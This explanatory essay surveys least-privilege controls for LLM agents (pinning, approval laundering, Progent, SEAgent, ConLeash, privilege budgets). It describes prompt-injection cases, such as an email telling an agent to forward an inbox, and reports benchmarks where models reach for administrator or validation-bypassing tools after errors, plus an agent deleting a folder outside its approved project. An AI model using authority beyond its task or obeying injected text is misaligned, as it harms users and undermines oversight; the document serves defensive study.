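A review covers one version of a tool. Li and colleagues explain that approval usually attaches to a skill's identity rather than its contents, so a skill that is changed later keeps its original approval. The change might come from the author or an attacker who has taken over the author's account. It might also come from an unpinned dependency, in which case the skill's own files stay the same.

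An allowlist that matches exact commands may still allow different versions of a tool. GitHub's sample allowlist includes a command ending in `@playwright/mcp@latest`, which fetches the newest release, so the code can change while the command stays the same. An allowlist entry should contain a version number or point to a copy that the company controls.

GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support autoUpdate for plugin marketplaces* (2026) announced that administrators can make plugins update automatically. NIST's guidance for CM-11 lists updates and security patches as examples of installations that organizations may permit. Allowing updates is often sensible for ordinary software, since old versions contain known flaws, but an update to a skill can rewrite the agent's instructions.

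A company can get most of the benefit of both approaches by running its own marketplace. A reviewer compares each outside update with the previous version and adds it to the marketplace if nothing is wrong. Automatic updates then deliver the reviewed version to every machine. If the company turns on automatic updates for a stranger's marketplace, the stranger decides which versions reach its machines. In GitHub's settings, an administrator can also tie a marketplace to one exact commit, a saved state of its repository, so that its contents can't change until somebody approves a new one.

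This kind of pinning doesn't work for a remote connector, because its provider can change the program without changing the address. The shop can save the list of tools and descriptions from the review and suspend the connector if the list changes. This check would catch a new "cancel booking" tool but not a change in what "track parcel" does with the data, so the shop also has to restrict the connector's credential to limit the damage.

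### Approvals that reach beyond the approved call

Even with every version fixed, a person may approve a short command that starts a much longer chain of actions. *Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that asked to install the packages for Vite, a tool for building websites. The approval record named the command correctly, but the command started a second script, as the package manager is designed to do, and the installation wrote files that were not listed in the record.

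They call this gap between a record and the effects of what was approved "approval laundering". It can occur without an attacker, though an attacker who can edit a project's scripts could exploit it. For example, `npm run build` runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "build". If somebody changes that script to also download a file, the approval screen still shows the same command.

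A policy that reads only the command can't tell the two cases apart. If $I(b)$ is everything the policy can read about a request $b$, and $F$ is the rule it applies, then

$$I(b_1) = I(b_2) \;\Rightarrow\; F(I(b_1)) = F(I(b_2))$$

The rule has to treat both requests alike, even if the company wants to allow one and refuse the other. A better rule won't help unless it has access to more information, such as the script itself.

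Zhang and colleagues compared 111 approval records with what happened afterward. They looked for six broad kinds of effect: starting processes, changing files, changing environment settings, using the network, using containers and using MCP.

| Information available before the decision | Records that missed an effect, of 111 | Of these, in 11 runs on public projects |
|---|---|---|
| The approval record's own fields | 40 | 10 |
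| Plus what such a command generally does | 17 | 2 |
| Plus the project's scripts and settings | 13 | 0 |

Most of the missing information was therefore available before anyone approved the command. None of the 40 gaps met the researchers' own definition of a confirmed security failure, which required evidence that someone had permitted the command and that the recorded effects came from exactly what they approved. Eight had only the evidence of permission.

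The researchers then tried to predict effects and add them to the record. On 17 new workflows, this cut the number of missing effects from ten to three. But the policy they tested required another approval in 17 of 18 cases, and in nine of those the command alone already suggested every kind of effect the workflow had. People who see that many requests may stop reading them. A narrower rule would have required another approval in only seven cases, but it would have missed two of the seven workflows in which the command alone left out an effect.

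The practical way to control installations is to run a package's setup scripts once, in a sandbox without credentials, and record what they do. A reviewer can then approve the installed result and distribute it, so the scripts don't have to run again on machines where an agent has real access.

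## Checking each tool call while the agent runs

Roles and installation controls determine which tools an agent can use, but the model still chooses among them at every step. The shop's agent may have a role that lets it look up a parcel with either a narrow tracking tool or one that queries the whole database. A check on each call would matter less if models reliably chose the narrower tool. Two studies from 2026 measured how often they do.

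### Over-privileged tool selection

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of 544 scenarios. In each scenario, an agent gets a task and six tools, any of which can complete the task alone. Three of the tools use ordinary permissions, and the other three have more authority than the task needs, such as administrator access or the ability to skip validation. In one scenario, the agent must change an employee's manager and can either use the normal personnel system or write directly to the employee database. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that the tools with ordinary permissions were sufficient.

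The agent had up to five turns, and the narrow tools returned temporary errors such as a failed connection. The researchers counted a scenario as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying every narrow tool. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The highest rates were 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, both small models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

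Errors made the problem much worse. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only five scenarios, but it switched to a powerful tool in 13 scenarios after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. For most models, the most common excesses were using administrator authority and bypassing safety checks.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help. One such method, AgentAlign, cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of harmful behavior from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of over-privileged selection rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense because the tasks in ToolPrivBench are harmless, so there is nothing to refuse. Yang and colleagues had more success training models specifically to prefer narrow tools and tolerate errors. Qwen3-8B's rate fell with little change in its general abilities, but it still used more authority than it needed in 27.0% of scenarios.

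### Showing agents each tool's privilege

A model might choose a powerful tool because the tool's description doesn't make its power obvious. In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested this in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They labelled every tool in ToolPrivBench with a class (read, write or administer) and a privilege rating from 1 to 10. They ran all 544 scenarios on eight models under five conditions: no signal, an instruction to follow least privilege, the labels, the instruction and labels together, and a control label that gave an unrelated response time. Each narrow tool failed the first time the agent called it and worked the second time, while the powerful tools always worked.

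In the table, "early use" means the agent used a powerful tool before trying all three narrow ones. "Safe finish" means it completed the task without using a powerful tool. All figures are percentages of scenarios.

| Model | Early use, no signal | Early use, labels | Early use, instruction | Early use, both | Safe finish, no signal | Safe finish, labels | Safe finish, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
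| Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 40.6 | 29.8 | 16.2 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4 | 48.0 | 21.3 | 6.8 | 11.8 | 14.0 | 31.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.9 | 3.9 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 69.1 | 41.4 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 19.1 | 9.9 | 2.9 | 18.8 | 21.5 | 51.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 50.9 | 52.4 | 65.8 |
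| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 20.0 |

The privilege labels reduced early use on every model except Claude, which had almost none to begin with. The largest drop was 19.3 percentage points, on Qwen3.5-397B. The response-time label didn't reduce early use on any model and raised it by 12.1 points on DeepSeek, so the improvement came from the information about privilege, not the extra text.

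However, the labels often only delayed the use of a powerful tool. On Qwen3.5-397B, early use fell by 19.3 points, but the share of scenarios in which the agent used a powerful tool after trying all three narrow ones rose by 15.1 points. In one scenario, the agent with labels tried each narrow tool once, got three errors and then used the same powerful tool it had chosen without labels. When it also had the instruction, which advises retrying at the same privilege level, it called the first narrow tool again and succeeded.

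An agent can't know that a second attempt will work, so using a powerful tool is easier to defend after three failures than after one. Stopping and telling somebody may still be safer. Claude often did this, which is why so few of its runs count as complete. Llama's low rate of early use of powerful tools is less encouraging. With labels, it completed 45.2% of tasks, down from 82.0%, because it often called tools that didn't exist.

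The labels in the experiment were also close to a best case, because their costs perfectly separated the narrow tools from the powerful ones in every scenario. In a smaller test on two models, most of the benefit remained after 30% of the costs were replaced with random numbers. This suggests that honest labeling mistakes would do limited harm, but it also means that a model may follow a false label. A company should therefore write the labels itself rather than copy them from a tool's author.

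Rates also vary between studies. Llama 3.1 8B selected a powerful tool too early in 55.9% of scenarios in the original study and 12.9% in the later one, which used a different setup. Both studies used simulated tools and scripted errors, and newer models may behave differently. Labels and an instruction are still easy enough to add that they are worth using. But on five of the eight models, less than a third of scenarios finished safely in every condition tested, so something outside the model needs to check its choice of tool.

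### What an enforcement point receives, checks and returns

The enforcement point checks each call after the model proposes it and before it runs. Surapani and colleagues say the check should ideally receive the chain of principals behind the request, the operation, the target, the arguments, the delegated scope, the time and state of the session, and a record of where the information behind the request came from. The session's state matters because a call that is reasonable at the start of a task may no longer be reasonable by the fiftieth step.

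The enforcement point compares this information with its policy. It can then allow the call, refuse it, change it (for example by narrowing a search) or refer it to a person. If it refuses, it should return a reason, so that the agent can try something else or explain the problem to the user.

Few enforcement points receive everything on the list, because what they can see depends on where they are. Surapani and colleagues compare six positions:

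| Position | What it can see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Next to the model | tool names and arguments | calls can take a route around it |
| In the program that runs the agent | the task, its earlier steps and any sub-agents | works within one agent framework only |
| Wrapped around one tool | that tool's arguments | can't detect the tool's hidden side effects |
| At the tool server or a gateway | the object requested and the token's claims | may not know the task or what prompted the call |
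| In the sandbox or operating system | files, processes and network connections | can't tell a proper email from an improper one |
| In the target service | the resource and the operation | often sees only whose credential it is |

A check in the target service is hard to bypass, but it may not have access to the conversation. Placing a check close to the model gives it more information about the task but makes it easier to bypass. The shop could use both, with its host checking whether a call fits Leo's question and the shipping service checking whether Leo is allowed to see parcels from that warehouse.

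### One call at five levels of least privilege

Surapani and colleagues also divide least privilege for agents into five levels. When Leo asks when parcel 1182 left the warehouse, the shop could apply them like this:

1. Tools visible: The host shows the model `get_shipment` and `get_order`, which questions from the warehouse usually need, and hides `issue_refund`.
2. Call needed: The model proposes `get_order`. The enforcement point refuses because Leo asked about a departure time, which is in the shipment record.
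3. Arguments: The model proposes `get_shipment` for every parcel sent that day. The enforcement point allows only parcel 1182.
4. Data returned: The shipment record includes the customer's address and a delivery note. The enforcement point removes both and returns only the scan times.
5. Delegation: If the agent asks a sub-agent to read the scans, the sub-agent gets permission to read parcel 1182's scans and nothing else.

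A role is enough for the first level, but it can help with the others only if somebody adds narrower roles or conditions. The fourth level also gives some protection against prompt injection, because malicious text in the delivery note never reaches the model.

The second level is the hardest to automate, because software has to work out from an ordinary sentence what a task requires. Surapani and colleagues describe PAuth, a system that derives the limits from the user's wording. They warn that the wording may be ambiguous and that someone may manipulate the prompt to request too much access.

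### Progent's rules for tools and arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) operates mainly at the first three levels. It is a module between an agent and its tools that compares every call with a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool and can set conditions on the arguments. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

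In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, which the agent should post to the user's Slack account. After the agent has read the list and looked up the account name, the policy contains four rules:

```
allow search_emails   if sender = alice@gmail.com and subject = "TODOs for the week"
allow get_slack_info
allow read_emails     if recent = 20
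allow send_slack_msg  if to = alice
```

One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. No rule allows `send_email`, so Progent blocks the call, and the agent then posts the summary. An email assistant's role would probably include sending email, because many of its other tasks require it. Progent can withdraw that permission for this task and limit Slack messages to a single recipient.

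Writing rules by hand for every request would be impractical, so a language model does it. The model writes the initial policy from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside text. It may propose changes as tool results come in, and some of those results may be malicious. Progent therefore checks each proposed change with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, a new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only if

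$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

Any other change counts as an expansion and needs approval, even if it removes ten permissions and adds one. An attacker who fools the model that writes the rules still can't gain a permission unless somebody approves it.

In the May 2026 version, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. The agents, which ran on GPT-4o, completed about as many tasks as before. A simpler defense, in which a model picks the necessary tools at the start and removes the others, stopped fewer attacks and interfered with more legitimate work. It could allow or remove a whole tool but could not restrict the tool's arguments.

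For these headline results, the researchers approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. The solver's check doesn't stop anything in that mode, so the 1.0% is evidence that GPT-4o writes good rules, but not that the guarantee works. On AgentDojo, keeping the initial policy fixed gave an attack success rate of 2.5%. Refusing all expansions was the safest automatic setting, and having a person review the initial policy and every expansion reduced the rate to zero. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few to consider.

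Progent's protection still depends on its rules. It did less well when Luo and colleagues tested it with their own rules for their PRISM study, although their measure covered more than attack success. On ASB, most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions looked relevant to the user's task, and the model allowed them. Hand-written rules based on knowledge of which tools to trust stopped those attacks too.

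### AgenTRIM's tool list for each step

AgenTRIM (Betser and colleagues, 2026) mainly controls which tools an agent can see. According to Surapani and colleagues, it reconstructs and verifies each tool's interface before the agent runs, so that later decisions can rely on the verified interface instead of the description that came with the tool. While the agent runs, AgenTRIM adjusts the available tools at each step and validates calls against the current status. Its evaluation uses AgentDojo's attacks.

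A static role can't change between steps in this way. The shop's parcel agent has permission to create tickets all night but spends most of that time reading scans. If the host offered the ticket tool only after the agent had found a stuck parcel, a malicious delivery note couldn't trigger a ticket while the agent was still searching. But the note would still be in the model's context when the tool became available, so this shortens the period of risk without ending it.

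Hiding tools also addresses the behavior that ToolPrivBench measured, because a model can't switch to a powerful tool after an error if the tool isn't on its list. Progent would block the same call, but only after the model had generated it. The drawback of hiding tools is that a wrong guess about the next step leaves the agent without a tool it needs, possibly with no indication that the tool exists.

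### SEAgent's rules for sequences of calls

SEAgent checks what happened before a call. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, base it on mandatory access control, in which central rules apply whatever an individual program or its user would prefer. SEAgent gives each tool five labels:

- whether it acts on something local, external or physical
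- whether it reads, writes or executes
- how sensitive the operation is
- whether its output is trusted or unfiltered
- whether that output is personal

Agents and document databases get similar labels. As the agents work, SEAgent draws a graph of how information moves among users, agents, tools and databases. Before each tool call, it looks for paths in the graph that match its policies. The researchers tested four:

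| If information has come from | SEAgent blocks |
|---|---|
| an external tool with unfiltered output | writing or executing with a tool of moderate or high sensitivity |
| a tool that reads highly sensitive personal data | sending email |
| a document database with unverified content | any tool above low sensitivity |
| an unverified agent | any tool above low sensitivity |

In one SEAgent example, a user asks an agent to read a new text message. The message contains an instruction to have the settings agent uninstall an application, and the first agent passes it on. The settings agent is allowed to uninstall applications, so a role check would approve the call. SEAgent traces the request back through both agents and blocks it. This is the same confused deputy problem as with the shop's refund agent, and SEAgent can detect it because its graph covers both agents.

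SEAgent reduced attack success to zero on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. Without a defense, attacks succeeded 39.1% of the time on AgentDojo and between 7% and 80% of the time on InjecAgent, depending on the type of attack. A system that refused every call would also stop every attack, so performance on ordinary tasks matters just as much. Ji and colleagues measured that on API-Bank, a separate benchmark of 214 tasks. SEAgent's accuracy was similar to an unprotected agent's, slightly higher on some tasks and lower on others. It wrongly blocked two tasks, both involving saving a record or making an appointment after reading Wikipedia.

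They suggest labeling the Wikipedia tool as trusted to prevent such refusals. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so this would also remove the protection. The shop would face the same choice with its parcel agent, which has to read a carrier's scans before it can rebook a parcel. Labeling the scans as unfiltered makes SEAgent block every rebooking, while labeling them as trusted removes its protection against a malicious delivery note from the same source. Splitting the source would help, since the shop could mark the scan times as trusted and the free-text notes as unfiltered.

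There is less evidence for systems with several agents. Ji and colleagues tested untrusted agents and confused deputies in a smart-lock case study. They also ran a larger multi-agent benchmark, but without labels or policy enforcement, so it measured speed and task success but not wrong refusals. An incomplete policy makes SEAgent too permissive, because it allows any call that matches no policy, and Progent too strict, because it blocks any call that matches no rule.

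### Human approval that people can keep up with

Progent and SEAgent can both pass a decision to a person, which is also OWASP's remedy for excessive autonomy. This safeguard works only if people read the requests. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that users were careless, since most of the requests may have been reasonable, but someone who approves nearly every request will find it hard to stay alert for the rare bad one.

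Many programs let users choose between "Allow once" and "Always allow". "Allow once" leads to repeated prompts, while "Always allow" covers every later use of the tool. If a user chooses "Always allow" for a file-search tool so that an agent can find a price list, the agent can later search the user's entire home folder without asking.

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a system for MCP tools that offers choices in between. ConLeash describes each call by its input, destination and effects, and by the sensitivity of the data. When it asks about the file search, the user can allow that file, its folder or something broader. It then prompts again only for calls outside the approved boundary. Users can also set rules in plain language, such as a ban on sending outsiders any file that isn't in the project folder. ConLeash enforces these rules even if the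 user has approved the tool.

The researchers tested ConLeash on 984 sequences of tool calls, most of which they designed to cross a boundary or break a rule. It allowed 98.3% of the harmless calls without a prompt and caught 99.4% of the others. They also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers, containing 1,435 tool calls. ConLeash detected 278 of the 291 calls that crossed a boundary, while "Always allow" detected none and Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model decides whether a call is safe, detected six.

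This comparison favors ConLeash because the researchers labeled the calls using its own definition of a boundary. Auto mode checks for calls that are dangerous in themselves and doesn't track what the user has already approved. In one session, the agent deleted a folder in a different project from the one the user had approved. A model might well classify a local deletion as routine, but ConLeash detected this one because the folder was outside the approved project.

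In a study with 16 people, 13 said they normally chose "Always allow" to get rid of prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. With ConLeash, participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions, compared with 13.3% when the only lasting option covered the whole tool. ConLeash's lasting permissions were narrower and let 41.9% of calls proceed without a prompt. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash. The group was small, though, and the figures don't measure how well people recognize harmful requests.

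A prompt's content matters as much as its frequency. Surapani and colleagues recommend showing the operation, target, arguments, kinds of data involved and sources that influenced the request, along with options to narrow or edit it. The enforcement point should supply these facts, because if the agent writes the explanation, an injected instruction can shape what the person reads.

### A budget for extra authority

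Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose elastic least privilege, in which an agent spends a limited budget on extra permissions. The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can borrow others for a limited time, up to a maximum that its owner sets. A separate ceiling forbids dangerous combinations regardless of the agent's budget. In their example, no session may combine untrusted input, sensitive data, and the ability to send data out or change something.

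Each borrowed permission has a power $w$: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The cost per minute of everything that the agent has borrowed is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{1-\phi}\sum_g h_g\, w_g$$

where $\phi$ is the fraction of the forbidden combination that the session has already reached, and $h_g$ starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes repeated requests. Suppose a coding agent has read public comments, which count as untrusted input, so $\phi$ is one-third. Reading the code of a public project then costs 1.5 units a minute. Writing to the project as well adds a way to send data out, which raises $\phi$ to two-thirds and the total cost to 12 units a minute.

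The agent can see these amounts before it chooses. In a simulated repair, an agent that read the code first and borrowed write access only for the last six minutes used 93 units. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240. In a second simulation, an injected instruction led an agent to request access to one private project after another. It had enough units for eight, and the owner received one request covering the next 22 instead of a separate prompt for each. The ceiling blocked the agent's attempt to publish anything from the projects.

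These simulations use parameters that the researchers chose to illustrate the idea, so they are not evidence that it works. In the October experiment with privilege labels, costs alone often only delayed the use of powerful tools. That experiment did not test costs with an enforced budget. The guarantees also require every credential to come from the system that manages the budget, because an agent that inherits a key from its host can use it without spending any of its budget. A budget limits how long an agent can hold private data, but the agent can leak the data in seconds. The ceiling therefore matters more than the price for actions that nobody can undo.

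### What run-time checks cost

Checking a call against fixed rules takes little time. SEAgent's policy checks took three to six milliseconds in its multi-agent tests, and ConLeash's took 8.2 milliseconds. Using a language model to interpret the call takes much longer. This step takes 4.69 seconds per call in ConLeash, which would add about 94 seconds to a task with 20 calls. Li and colleagues expect that preparing and storing the interpretations in advance would remove most of this delay.

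Another drawback of SEAgent is its memory system, which clears the agent's context after each request and uses a model to retrieve whatever the next request needs. With this system switched on, API-Bank tasks that use one tool took 5.79 seconds instead of 1.83. Accuracy fell from 74.4% to 50.0% on tasks that use two tools, but rose from 75.8% to 77.8% on tasks with one tool and from 66.7% to 77.8% on tasks with three or more.

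Wrong refusals interrupt legitimate work and may also change what the agent does next. A refusal looks much like a tool failure to a model, and ToolPrivBench found that failures lead many models to choose more powerful tools. Progent's default message also suggests that the agent try other tools or arguments. None of these studies measured whether refusals have the same effect as errors, but a designer should assume that they can. The enforcement point has to check the agent's next attempt just as strictly, and its refusal message could suggest a narrower alternative or tell the agent to stop.

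Somebody also has to write the policies. AC4A needs a mapping from each call to its resources, and SEAgent needs labels for every tool. For SEAgent's benchmarks, a language model drafted the labels and people corrected them. ConLeash turns users' sentences into rules. It succeeded with 45 of the 48 sentences that participants wrote, but failed on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos". In the benchmark, it also failed to enforce a ban on inviting outsiders to calendar events, because its rule language could not distinguish outsiders from colleagues.

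Some calls are not risky enough to justify every check. Surapani and colleagues suggest letting low-risk reads proceed with a narrow token and a log entry, having a server check medium-risk operations, and asking a person to approve payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. The shop would then run fast, fixed checks on every parcel lookup and require a manager's approval only for rebookings and refunds.

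### Permitted calls that serve the wrong purpose

Suppose a carrier has lost parcel 1182, and a manager has approved a new booking with the best available carrier. One carrier's website contains text that leads the model to prefer that carrier, even though its service costs twice as much and takes longer. The agent needs the booking tool and calls it for the correct parcel, with an approved carrier. The agent receives only the data it should and delegates nothing. The call passes the checks at all five levels, even though the shop pays more for a slower delivery.

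Shi and colleagues say that Progent cannot prevent this kind of attack, because the attacker stays within the permissions the task needs. SEAgent could refuse any booking that follows from text on a carrier's website, but the agent has to read those websites to compare carriers. A manager could catch the mistake, but only by comparing the carriers again, which is the work the shop wanted the agent to do.

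Permitted calls can also reveal too much when combined. Surapani and colleagues describe an assistant with access to a person's calendar, location, email and contacts. Each lookup may be proper, but together they could reveal a relationship that no single source disclosed. An enforcement point that checks calls one at a time would allow them all. A rule that tracks information between tools would also have to account for what a model can infer from that information.

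The shop can still limit the damage without judging the agent's reasons. It could refuse bookings that cost over 20% more than the cheapest approved carrier's price, and choose carriers that allow free cancellation for a day. A manipulated agent could still pick the wrong carrier, but the shop would lose a few dollars at most and have time to correct the booking.
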